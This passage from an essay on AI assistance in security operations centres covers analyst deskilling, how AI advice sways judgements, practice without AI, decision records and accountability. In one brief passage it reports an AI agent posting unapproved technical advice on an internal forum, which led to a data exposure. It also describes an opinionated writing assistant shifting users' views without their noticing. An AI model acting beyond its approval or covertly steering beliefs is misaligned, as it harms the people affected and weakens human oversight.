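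A better test would assign new analysts at random to work with or without AI drafts for six months, then have both groups work through the same past cases without AI. Few SOCs hire enough people for this, so several would have to pool their results.

### Misjudging the influence of advice

People often misjudge what AI help has done for them. Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2026), in *AI makes you smarter but none the wiser*, had 246 people use AI on 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. The participants scored about three points higher than a comparison population but overestimated their scores by about four points. Maier, Schwabe and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Against Deskilling*, describe an earlier experiment in which school students practised mathematics with unrestricted AI, then did worse in an exam without it and didn't recognise the decline.

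People do have some sense of how much they are learning, however. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment, developers with the assistant rated their own learning lower than the others did, and they also scored lower on the quiz. This is a reason to take self-reports seriously without relying on them. *To Boldly Go Where No One Has Gone Before* (Choudhuri, 2026) surveyed 331 Microsoft developers, some of whom described learning new skills with AI. Many of them may be right, but the survey didn't test whether they had learned those skills.

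People probably find it harder to notice an influence on a single judgement. Tariq and colleagues recorded eight cases in which someone abandoned a correct answer for the model's wrong one. In the phishing task, participants were more likely to follow the model when its answers sounded definite. Someone swayed by that tone would probably say the evidence had convinced them.

AI can also change what people believe while they write. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) asked 1,506 people to write about whether social media is good for society. Some wrote with an AI assistant that favoured one side. The assistant affected the opinions they expressed in their texts and in a survey afterwards, and many didn't notice its slant. An analyst who edits an AI's account of an intrusion might similarly come to regard it as her own conclusion.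 The effect may be weaker for her, because she can check the account against logs, while an opinion about social media is harder to check.

Feeling that a decision is one's own is different from having made it. Maier and colleagues cite a creativity experiment in which an assistant that asked questions and left the ideas to the user preserved people's sense of ownership, but made the task feel like more work. If that sense comes partly from effort, it can come from effort spent on something other than the decision. An analyst who spends 20 minutes rewording an AI's draft report may feel that it is hers without having checked whether the attack succeeded. A colleague may spend 20 minutes in the logs, find that the draft is right and file it unchanged, feeling that he has only signed it. Only the colleague made a decision, so a staff survey about ownership would give the wrong result for both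 of them.

### Practice without AI

**Regularly working without AI** may help people keep a skill, but the evidence is mixed. The Polish doctors did this and still found fewer adenomas, although their unaided days made the decline visible.

A single team would struggle to see such a decline in its own figures, because it would need about 800 cases before and 800 after to reliably detect a fall from 28% to 22%. More realistically, a senior colleague can read the unaided work and see what the analyst no longer thinks to check. The colleague can also catch mistakes before they do harm, or the team can avoid that risk by using old cases.

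The team also has to switch the AI off, because asking people not to use it isn't enough. In one of Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies, 35% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway. In the next pilot, which included an explicit warning, about 25% still did.

**Drills with the system off** let people practise handling a serious attack without the risks of a real one. Hahn and colleagues staged a data breach and a ransomware attack on a small network, then used them in five training sessions with 25 university students. The students had no security tools or playbook. In the first scenario, they had to ask a researcher for each set of records and explain why they wanted it. They also wrote a report and discussed the case afterwards.

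Having to justify each request is the most useful part of this design, because deciding what to look for is what an AI assistant does for an analyst. The students enjoyed the sessions and thought they would help their careers. But the study had no comparison group and didn't test whether the sessions made anyone better at investigating real incidents. A SOC could use the same format with one of its own past incidents, which would also show whether the team could cope if the AI tool failed.

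**Rotation** means analysts work without AI for a longer period, such as a month. It has the least supporting evidence. The Norwegian doctors performed normally after the AI was gone, while the Polish doctors did worse on days between AI use, so long blocks might work better than single shifts. That is a guess from two studies with different doctors, AI systems and measures. Rotation also takes more staff time, since someone has to cover the slower work.

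Junior staff can also learn while the AI is on. A supervisor might let a trainee ask it what a type of log contains but not what the verdict should be, which resembles the concept-only approach in Shen and Tamkin's experiment.

The evidence is firmer for telling people how they use the tool. Maier and colleagues had people practise fractions with an assistant that gave complete answers only on request. Between problems, some participants saw how much help they had asked for and what this meant for their learning. They requested fewer answers and did better on a later test without AI. Their odds of a correct answer were about 1.5 times as high as those of other participants, so if the others got 60% right, they would get about 69%. Awarding points for using less help made no measurable difference. The experiment had 704 participants, but practising fractions is very different from investigating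 intrusions, so a SOC should treat monthly feedback of this kind as a trial that takes little effort.

### A short decision record

A decision record can help with self-knowledge if the reviewer writes part of it before she sees the advice. Suppose an alert reports that someone has set up a rule to forward a finance employee's invoices to an outside address. The record might read:

> At 10:42, before I saw the tool's advice, I thought this was probably malicious because the rule was new and the login came from a network the account holder hadn't used before. At 10:47, the tool said it was benign because she was travelling. That made me think the login may be hers, but I still didn't trust the rule. Her hotel booking matched the login, but when I rang her on the number in the staff directory, she said she hadn't created the rule. At 10:56, I decided it was malicious, deleted the rule, locked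 the account and escalated the case. I would have reversed that decision if she had created the rule herself and the address belonged to our accountants.

If the analyst wrote the first entry after seeing the verdict, she might remember her earlier view as closer to the tool's than it was. In the last entry, she has to name something that could prove her wrong, so a colleague knows what to look for if the case comes up again. The AI shouldn't draft any of the entries.

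"The advice changed nothing" is a good entry, and it will be common when the tool is reliable. It becomes suspicious when it conflicts with the rest of the record. If an analyst regularly writes it but switched to the tool's verdict in a third of the cases where she and the tool had disagreed, she doesn't know how much the tool influences her. Showing her that comparison resembles the feedback that Maier and colleagues tested, though nobody seems to have tested it with decision records.

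The record in the example takes a few minutes to write, so a team can't ask for one on every alert. If the form were mandatory on a busy queue, people would soon fill it in with copied phrases. It makes sense to ask for a record when a decision could do serious harm, and for a small random sample of other decisions.

### Blame and answerability

An investigator can also use a record with a name on it to decide whom to blame. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish (2019) warned about this in *Moral Crumple Zones*. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, the person closest to an automated system takes the blame for its failure, even though she had little control over it. This protects the system and the organisations behind it.

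One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447. In 2009, ice blocked the aircraft's speed sensors over the Atlantic, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control. All 228 people on board died. The pilots made serious mistakes, but automation had also left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions. An employer that lets its analysts' skills fade and then blames them for missing an attack would be doing something similar.

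Meta came close to this when it said that better checks by the engineer would have prevented its March data exposure. That may be true, but it doesn't explain why an AI agent could post unapproved technical advice on an internal forum, or why a single employee could expose the data by following it.

There is still a good case for holding the named person accountable. Someone has to explain the decision to the people it harmed and help put it right, and a language model can't take on that duty. The reviewer also often has real control, since she can open the log, ask for more time or refuse to approve. If nobody expected her to explain the decision, she would have less reason to do these things, and "the AI said so" would become a complete excuse.

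Someone answerable for a decision owes an explanation of it, which may show that someone else deserves the blame. Suppose an analyst wrongly closes an alert. If she had the contradicting record open and ignored it, much of the fault is hers. If her manager gave her 400 alerts in an eight-hour shift, she had 72 seconds for each, and the manager should answer for that. If the tool never collected the record, the supplier and whoever chose the tool's data sources should explain why.

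The decision record should also state how much time the reviewer had and which evidence she couldn't get. Without those details, her signature makes her look more in control than she was. Reviewers also need to be able to write "I could not check this" and pass the case on without a penalty. Otherwise they will stop writing it, and the company will have only signatures, with no way to tell from them which cases went unchecked.
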